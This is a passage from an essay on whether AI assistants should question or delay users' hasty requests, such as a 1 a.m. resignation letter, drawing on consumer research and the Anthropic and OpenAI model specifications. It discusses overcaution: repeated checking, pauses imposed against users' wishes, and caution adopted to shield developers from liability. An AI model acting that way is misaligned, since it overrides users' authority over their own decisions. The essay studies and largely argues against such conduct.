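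Most buyers may simply be happy with what they bought. Sovern describes a 1981 survey for the Federal Trade Commission in which 78 percent of buyers were very satisfied with purchases from door-to-door and similar sellers, and nobody had used the three-day rule. But 82 percent received their goods only after the three days were over, so most had to decide whether to cancel before seeing what they had bought. Only 28 buyers were less satisfied, and nearly all of them did nothing about it. Of those who did nothing, 27 percent said they didn't want to offend the salesperson.

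Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers may also be offering better deals because buyers can back out. If so, the right to back out would do some good even if nobody used it. That explanation doesn't apply to a resignation, because an undo button in the user's mailbox gives the employer no reason to behave better.

Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that Australian consumers rarely cancel when a long time passes between their first enquiry and signing the contract. They have presumably done their thinking by then. Likewise, a user who has been planning to resign for months would gain nothing from a right to cancel until morning, though it would do no harm.

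In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison reports an online survey experiment with 759 consumers. People offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when the alternative was arguably better. He argues that people value a thing more once they feel they own it, and that admitting a mistake takes effort. He proposes instead that a contract should lapse unless the buyer confirms it a day or two later.

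For the letter, this is the difference between "sends at eight unless you cancel" and "stays a draft unless you confirm at eight". The second would surely stop more letters, but some users who did nothing would have forgotten or been busy. About 30 percent of Harrison's consumers responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. If the assistant uses the second rule, it should at least ask again in the morning.

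### A few seconds on a screen

Short pauses are easier to study because apps can add them for thousands of users. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) tested an app that people install to cut down on their use of other apps. When a user tries to open Instagram, for example, one sec shows a message, imposes a brief wait and offers the option of not opening it.

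Over six weeks, 280 users backed out of 36 percent of their attempts to open the apps they had chosen. By the end, they also tried to open these apps 37 percent less often than in the first week. Together, the two changes cut actual openings by 57 percent. Users also said they were more satisfied with their use of the apps, which is closer to what matters than the number of openings.

A separate online experiment with 500 people tested the app's three features one at a time, using social media videos. The option to dismiss the video had the largest effect. The delay had a smaller effect, and the message asking people to think had none. An email assistant might therefore help more by offering a "Keep as draft" button than by showing a countdown or asking "Have you thought this through?" However, closing Instagram has no downside for the user, while leaving a resignation unsent means staying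 in the job.

Hasty messages are a closer match for the letter. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 219,052 Twitter users. Two of the three researchers worked at Twitter. For six weeks, half of the users saw a prompt, at most twice a day, when they were about to post a reply that the company's software flagged as offensive. They could edit the reply, delete it or post it unchanged.

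When prompted, users posted 69 percent of replies unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. They sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than users who saw no prompts, and about as many replies in total. The drop in offensive replies was much smaller than the 31 percent of prompted replies that users revised or cancelled, presumably because some revised replies were still offensive and users could post others without a prompt after reaching the limit of two prompts a day.

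The trial's main aim was to make Twitter less unpleasant for everyone, so a drop in offensive replies counts as success whatever the senders thought of it. But Katsaros and colleagues also expected prompted users to regret fewer tweets and so delete fewer later. They found no difference between the groups, with users in both deleting about 18 tweets each.

That result is weaker evidence about regret than it seems. The prompt led each user to revise or cancel only about 0.6 tweets on average. Even if users would otherwise have regretted and deleted all of those, the difference would have been too small to detect reliably among 18 deletions that people made for all sorts of reasons. The trial also can't show whether users were glad of the prompt.

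### Getting used to it

Twitter users were most likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw the prompt. With each further prompt, they became more likely to post the reply unchanged. This was true both of people who saw few prompts and of those who saw many, so the trend wasn't only due to the most determined posters seeing the most prompts.

The effects of one sec seem to last longer. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation on the app, followed 1,039 users for an average of 13 weeks and found that they still opened their chosen apps less often and spent less time in them. But these users had installed the pause themselves and could turn it off, which some did on certain days of the week. An assistant that imposes a pause on everyone would probably produce results more like Twitter's.

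The dissertation also found that people with more self-awareness and a greater tendency to reflect changed their behaviour more. If the same holds for email, a pause may be least helpful to the people who most often act without thinking. A stronger barrier might help them. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a systematic review in which locking people out of apps worked better than sending them notifications, though users often found the rigid limits frustrating.

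Users may get used to their assistant's questions in general, even though they resign too rarely to get used to a question about resigning. A user who clicks through 20 confirmation boxes a day for calendar invitations and takeaway orders will probably click through the one about their job too. For users to notice that question, the assistant should ask very few others.

A pause may keep working without making people better at stopping themselves. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a randomised trial of an app that interrupted people when they reached time limits they had set. They spent less time on the apps that caused them most trouble, but their self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to manage, did not rise significantly. This fits Mill's worry about unpractised self-control, although the trial didn't test that directly.

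### Taking the pause away

If pauses prevent hasty decisions, removing a pause should lead to more of them. Online shops have done this with one-click buying, which lets customers order without going through a checkout. In *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, Unal and Park (2021) studied an Asian retailer of shoes, clothes and other goods that introduced one-click buying in 2017. They compared 977 customers who signed up with similar customers drawn from 17,229 who hadn't.

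In the year after signing up for faster buying, customers spent 17.4 percent more than they otherwise would have. The published version, *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (2023), uses 35 months of data instead of 32. Louise Lee (2023), who reported on it for Cornell University, gives the average increase as 28.5 percent. Both figures depend on how well the researchers matched the two groups. People sign up when they expect to buy more, and matching on past behaviour can't entirely correct for that.

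In data that included returned goods, Unal and Park found only limited evidence that the old checkout had been saving people from impulse purchases. Customers who signed up also visited the site 18.5 percent more often, spent longer on each visit and bought from a wider range of categories. Many of the extra purchases may have been things they wanted but had previously found too much trouble to order.

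The checkout had probably stopped both kinds of purchase, and sales figures can't separate them. Any count of letters that users abandon after a question has the same problem, because it will include both hasty letters like Ben's and settled ones like Ruth's.

### Asking people afterwards

None of these experiments had a conversational assistant question or delay a user's choice. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* reviews 32 studies, five of which used friction, and covers AI-enabled systems, but it is about people who spend too much time on their devices. To find out whether an assistant's question helps people who want to resign, a developer would need to run its own trial and decide what to measure.

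One possible way to judge a pause is to compare what people do with what they said they intended. Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, treat phone use as a problem when people intend to stop but carry on, and measured this gap in 37 Android users over at least two weeks. This comparison works for scrolling, where people often know at the time that they would rather stop. But a user who tells an assistant "send it" at 1 a.m. intends to send it, so there is no gap for a pause to close unless an earlier, conflicting plan counts for more than what they want now.

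A trial could also measure reversals by counting how many people try to withdraw their resignation, as the sales director did on the Monday, and how many of those who held back resign a week later anyway. Both are easy to observe, but they leave out people who regret a decision and do nothing about it, like most of the dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey.

The best measure is probably whether people approve of how things turned out once they are calm and have lived with the result. The developer would have to survey everyone, including those who never sent their letter, since people can regret staying as well as leaving. It would also have to choose at random whose requests the assistant questions. It could then compare total regret in the two groups.

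Suppose 1,000 users send their letters without the assistant questioning them, and 100 later regret it. (These figures are invented.) The table shows two possible results of asking first. In both, 50 letters go unsent.

| Out of 1,000 users | No question | Mostly stops hasty letters | Mostly stops settled ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Users who regret sending | 100 | 60 | 80 |
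| Users who regret not sending | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Total who regret the outcome | 100 | 70 | 110 |

A developer that counted only unsent letters would count 50 in both cases and call both a success. In the second case, the question would have left more people unhappy than if the assistant had sent the letters without asking.

The answer may also depend on when the developer follows up with users. Someone who resigned may regret it in the first month without pay and be glad of it a year later, so a single follow-up after a week would favour the pause. The developer should ask at least twice, and separately record whether anyone lost an offer or missed a deadline during the pause.

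To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 7 percent in the share of people who regret their decision, such a trial would need answers from about 1,350 people in each group. That number could be hard to reach because resignations are rare and people who are embarrassed about one may not reply. A developer could start with something more common, such as angry emails to colleagues, but the results might not hold for resignations, because people can apologise for an angry email the next day.

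## Who is entitled to impose a pause

No developer has yet run a trial of that size, and for now the companies that build AI assistants mostly decide without one whether an assistant should question a resignation letter before sending it. Two of the largest companies have published long documents on how they want their models to behave, and both documents discuss users who may be about to make a mistake.

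### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. The company wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Claude may express concern about a risky personal choice, but the decision is the person's. The document also describes checking in more than a task requires as a fault.

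Anthropic also writes that being helpful means more than following instructions naively, and should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". Such care is usually compatible with treating people as adults. The two can conflict when a user wants help with a furious resignation letter, because someone could always argue that the user's deep interest lies in keeping the job.

Anthropic mostly leaves such conflicts to the model's judgement. It prefers judgement to rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and because a narrow rule can have wide effects on a model's character. In its example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. A rule to ask every upset user "Are you sure?" could easily have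 the same effect.

Anthropic accepts that rules make sense where errors are serious enough that predictability matters, or where judgement may not be reliable. A rule that an assistant must ask a fixed question before writing any resignation letter is reasonable on both grounds. Losing a job is serious, and models are bad at judging moods but very good at following explicit rules about when to ask, at least in Pochampally's tests.

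OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. The guidance now rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

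*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage from the new Spec in which OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The second undermines the person's agency by "substituting its own judgment", which is close to Shiffrin's definition of paternalism. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, and the model can raise that "when appropriate". But it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

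That last rule is right about something important. Ben hasn't withdrawn his letter, even if an assistant is 90 percent sure, with good reason, that he will want it back by morning.

### What the two documents mean for the letter

Both Anthropic and OpenAI would have the assistant send the letter eventually. Anthropic's document treats needless checking as a fault, so the assistant would tend to make a single remark and then send the letter promptly. OpenAI's document gives the model a more active part in helping the user reflect, which leaves more room for a question, but also for too many. On Mowshowitz's reading, the model should check whenever it predicts that the person might not endorse the request on reflection. A request made at 1 a.m. with swearing easily meets that condition.

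The same passage also mentions users who come to see that a choice that feels harder in the moment serves their deeper commitments better. Ruth lost her nerve in October and again in January, so for her the harder choice is to send the letter, even though people will probably read the passage as a reason to put up with a job. An assistant that took the passage seriously would be as ready to remind Ruth why she wrote those letters as to remind Ben that he likes his job.

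OpenAI doesn't settle what "when appropriate" means, or whether a furious "yes" is enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers nearly everybody would give, so they help little with difficult cases. This is partly true of the angry email, since hardly anyone objects to an assistant mentioning once that the sender might regret it. The hard cases start when the assistant asks a second time, or waits until eight to send the email.

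Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a more informative example from the Spec. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a molten chocolate cake. The model should ask once whether the user wants an exception, and place the order if they confirm. If the same user orders cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask anything, because the rule didn't cover sweets for other people.

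This is the mildest way to honour a precommitment. If the user's rule is "never let me send work email after midnight", the assistant asks one question about the resignation letter and none about a spreadsheet that a colleague in Singapore needs by morning. This approach is less helpful to a user who added "even if I tell you to cancel this rule". Under the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a later instruction replaced an earlier one with the same authority if the two conflicted. Read strictly, this means that the user's request at 1 a.m. always overrides the rule they set in March.

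It also matters whether the user stated a preference or the assistant inferred it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the new Spec, preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. If an assistant concludes from two years of emails that a user values security, that conclusion can't outweigh "send this now". The model may still use such inferences to help. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers who has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may take this into account if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. An assistant asked to send a resignation letter could likewise ask, "You told me in May that you were staying until Christmas. Is that still the plan?"

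In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions. Users can dismiss them. The reminders depend on session length, so they imply little about the user's judgement, and they don't delay any request. An assistant that pauses before sending a user's email assumes much more authority, even if the pause takes less time.

### Who can turn it off

The authority of a pause also depends on who can remove it. The Model Spec determines this through a "chain of command", which assigns every instruction a level. OpenAI defined five levels in the 2025 version, and Mowshowitz finds their order fundamentally unchanged in the new one. Suppose a product has a rule that the assistant must ask before sending any resignation letter. The table shows how hard the rule would be to remove at each level.

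| Level of the rule | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|
| Guideline | Context can be enough, such as a user who has always wanted things sent at once |
| User | The user has to say so, as in "stop asking me before you send things" |
| Developer | The business that built the product has to change it |
| System | OpenAI has to change it for that product or group of users |
| Root | Nobody using or building the product can remove it |

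The same pause message can be optional or nearly binding, depending on the level of the instruction behind it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. For a pause meant for the user's own good, the user level seems slightly better. A model can drop a guideline because of what it guesses from the user's tone, and such guesses are unreliable. A user-level instruction gives way to an explicit "stop asking", which leaves much less to interpret.

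OpenAI has moved toward letting users decide. The 2025 version of its Model Spec listed sending an email among the actions that can be difficult or impossible to reverse and called for extra care with them. In October 2026 the company changed the control of such side effects from a root-level principle to a user-level one, which users can override. Mowshowitz is sad to see it demoted. The principle may well belong at a higher level when it protects other people, but when the only person at risk is the one giving the instruction, it is hard to see why they shouldn't be able to waive it.

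Pauses imposed by developers are more troubling. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the model within whatever the developers allow. A user of an email product therefore can't switch off a pause that its developer has decided to keep. OpenAI relied on competition to address this, expecting developers who restrict their users too much to do worse in an open market.

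Competition protects people who can easily switch email apps, but it does little for employees whose firm chose the assistant and has an interest in whether they resign. Competition may also remove useful pauses, because people choosing an app remember when it wouldn't send their email but may never learn that a question would have saved their job.

### Rules on paper

A user can't tell from the developers' published rules how an assistant will actually respond at 1 a.m. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*), and Anthropic admits much the same about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules. A program wrote requests to test each statement, and the developer's own models judged whether the answers complied.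 *SpecEval* found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

This test is lenient in that it used a company's models to grade that company's own work, but harsh in that the program adapted its requests to find failures, which ordinary users don't do. The developers have since released newer models. Still, a written promise to respect the user's decision is best read as a statement of the company's aim. It is valuable mainly because outsiders can hold the company to it. A user who complains that "the model asked me four times" has a much stronger case if the company has written that it shouldn't.

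### What users accept

Perhaps users don't mind being questioned. OpenAI has at least asked the public how its models should behave. It wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed the Spec in some of the places where they disagreed.

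Surveys like this one can help a developer find the default that will annoy the fewest people, but they are less useful as a source of permission. If 80 percent of people approve of an assistant asking a question before it sends a late-night email, the other 20 percent still haven't consented, and a majority normally has no say in when a stranger leaves their job. People also tend to answer surveys when they are calm. Read and van Leeuwen's office workers misjudged what they would want when hungry, and someone who approves of a pause in the abstract may be just as wrong about how it will feel when they are angry. Their calm approval still has some value, but a developer should ask again after people have lived with the pause for a while.

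People who design restrictions make mistakes of their own. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) let some participants decide which payments other people could choose between. These participants often removed the impatient options, although they could have offered advice, and believed this was good for the other people. They did it even when every payment lay in the future, so they can't only have been protecting people from the temptation of immediate money. They acted as though they wanted others to live up to the aspirations they had for themselves, rather than mainly removing options they themselves would have liked help resisting.

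The people at a software company who write an assistant's rules probably have good salaries and like their work, and they may well think they should be more patient. They would see a resignation at 1 a.m. as an obvious case for a pause, but not a decision to stay for a sixth year with a bullying manager, because staying requires no action. A designer who had once stayed too long in a bad job might write different rules with just as much confidence.

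The finding is about students and payments, not software, but it gives designers a reason to distrust the thought "I would want to be stopped". That thought is mostly evidence about the designer, even though it feels like evidence about users. It is more reliable to ask users whose requests the assistant questioned whether they were glad it did.

### One default for everyone

An overcautious friend affects a handful of people, whereas OpenAI was already describing its systems in 2025 as interacting with hundreds of millions. To take a hypothetical example, if an assistant asked each of its 200 million users one unnecessary question a week, and each took five seconds to answer, the questions would take up about 32 years of people's time every week.

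The effect on decisions could matter more. If a million people a year asked the same assistant to send a resignation, and a question led 5 percent of them to stay, 50,000 people would be in jobs they would otherwise have left. Perhaps 30,000 of them would be relieved, like Ben, and the other 20,000 would be like Ruth. There would also be some effect on wages, since employers have less reason to raise pay when fewer people leave. A friend or colleague who asks "Are you sure?" doesn't reach enough people to have these effects.

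Koralus worried that when steering on this scale differs from person to person, people can't compare it or argue about it. If an assistant asks everyone the same question before a resignation, people can at least document the question and criticize it publicly. But a mistake in a uniform policy affects everyone at once, and if the main assistants copy each other's defaults, users may have no alternative.

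*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow the chain of command, not to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. Otherwise, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that sets a default for hasty requests is judging prudence rather than morality, but it takes charge of no less, because most of what people do with their lives is a matter of prudence, including when to leave a job or a marriage.

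### Whose interests a pause serves

So far this section has assumed that the developer wants the user to do well. Developers also have to earn money, and different businesses earn it from different kinds of hasty decisions by users.

An assistant run by the shop that sells the $1,900 exercise bike makes money for its owner when the user buys, so the owner would prefer that it leave out the line about return terms. If the same user asks to cancel a subscription, the owner has an incentive to add questions: "Are you sure? You'll lose your saved workouts. Would you like to pause for a month first?" Someone who cares about the user could say any of this. The business reveals its motive by treating purchases as autonomous choices and cancellations as impulsive.

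A company that sells an assistant by monthly subscription has different incentives. It has little stake in whether the user buys the bike, but it wants the user to renew. A long, sympathetic talk about the quarrel with the manager may do more for renewals than sending the letter immediately. Sending it immediately might also help renewals if users like speed, but either choice would serve the user's career only by accident.

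Developers can also benefit from making their assistants cautious. The 2025 Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is central to its commercial success, but warns against overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability. A developer worried about bad press might prefer a pause that does users no good on average, because an assistant that sends an impulsive resignation is more likely to make the news than one that makes the user wait.

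Both companies have tried to limit these pressures. OpenAI has committed to putting users' benefit ahead of revenue, and Clubic reports that one example in the new Spec rules out pushing a paid plan on a free user who is short of money and only needs coding tips and help with emails. Anyone can test that example by opening a free account. The broader commitment concerns what the company intends when it trains its models, which outsiders can't observe, though they can check whether the assistant pauses more readily before actions that cost the company money.

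### When the law requires the pause

A legislature has a stronger claim to impose a pause than a company does. People can vote it out, its rules are public, and it has no subscription revenue at stake when someone ignores them. Even Conly, who accepts overriding choices that people have confirmed, wants elected governments to do it.

A legally required pause can still override a decision that wasn't impulsive. One rule raised in discussions of the European Union's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require assistants to get a buyer's confirmation for a purchase even if the buyer had already authorised automatic buying. Suppose a user calmly decides they don't want to think about buying coffee again, and tells an assistant to reorder it whenever it runs low, as long as it costs less than $15. Under such a rule, the assistant would have to ask the user before every order.

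Some decent reasons for such a rule have nothing to do with the user's judgement. The assistant may buy the wrong thing, a seller may have manipulated it, or the user may have "authorised" the purchase by ticking a box without reading it. In these cases, confirmation protects the user from other people and from faulty software, and Mill would not object. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI already requires approval and a biometric check for purchases through its ChatGPT Wallet, presumably for similar reasons. But these reasons are much weaker if the user wrote the instruction and the assistant is carrying it out correctly. The remaining justification looks like a judgement that people shouldn't be allowed to stop paying attention to their spending.

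Two examples in the Model Spec, both described by Clubic, suggest a narrower rule. In one, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices of up to $5,000 without asking. The model pays them but stops if the supplier's bank details change, because fraud often begins that way. In the other, the model plans a business trip to London within limits the user has approved, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and may not exceed them even if that would serve the user better. A law could require confirmation when something falls outside what the user authorised, but not for the coffee. It could also let people waive the routine confirmation, but only in a separate step and not by ticking a box during set-up.

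For resignations, a law might do better to place the requirement on the employer. A right to withdraw a resignation within two days would help people who sent the letter from their own phone as well as people with assistants. It would have helped the sales director, assuming the two days didn't include the weekend. Ruth's letter would still go out tonight, though her employer would have to wait two days to be sure she was leaving.

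### Safeguards

When a company does impose a pause, the simplest safeguard that would make it easier to defend is for the assistant to announce the pause and give the real reason. According to KIberblick, the new Spec requires a model to answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context, and users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. A user could then ask why the assistant stopped them and learn, for example, that it was because of something they said in May.

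Explaining a pause to the user works well if a written rule triggered it. "I ask this before every resignation letter" is short, and the user can check it against the published rules. If the model paused because of a general impression of the user's mood, its explanation is just more text it generated, and may not match what produced the question. This is another reason to tie pauses to the type of action.

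Users should also be able to turn the question off. "Just send it" should get tonight's letter sent without changing the setting, while "Never ask me this again" should turn the question off for good. KIberblick notes that the Spec tells models not to store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so, which is the right rule here. People who want the pause to be hard to remove can ask for that themselves. Some furious users will turn it off and go ahead, and a hard paternalist will think this defeats the purpose. A soft paternalist can accept it, because a user who goes to the trouble of turning the question off has more or less confirmed that they mean what they asked for.

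Most users are already protected from an unwanted pause because they can leave, as long as the assistant doesn't withhold the finished letter during the pause. Users who can't easily get around the assistant should be able to end the pause with a single word.

The last proposal is a record of pauses, which would list each one with its trigger and what the user did next. People could then judge the assistant by its results. Someone who sees that it paused 40 of their requests last year, and that they went ahead unchanged with 38, may decide that the other two justified the interruptions, or may turn the pauses off. Totals across all users would be more revealing, because they would give researchers information that a published specification can't. Researchers could check whether the assistant questions people more often when they write in a second language, and whether it pauses before cancellations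 but not before purchases.

But a log of pauses also records people at bad moments. Most people would not want a court, a partner or a hacker to read "Held at 1:04 a.m., user appeared angry." The log could leave out moods and keep only the type of action and the outcome. Even that would be too much on a work account if the employer can see it, because Ruth's manager could learn from a single line that she tried to resign on Tuesday night and then didn't.
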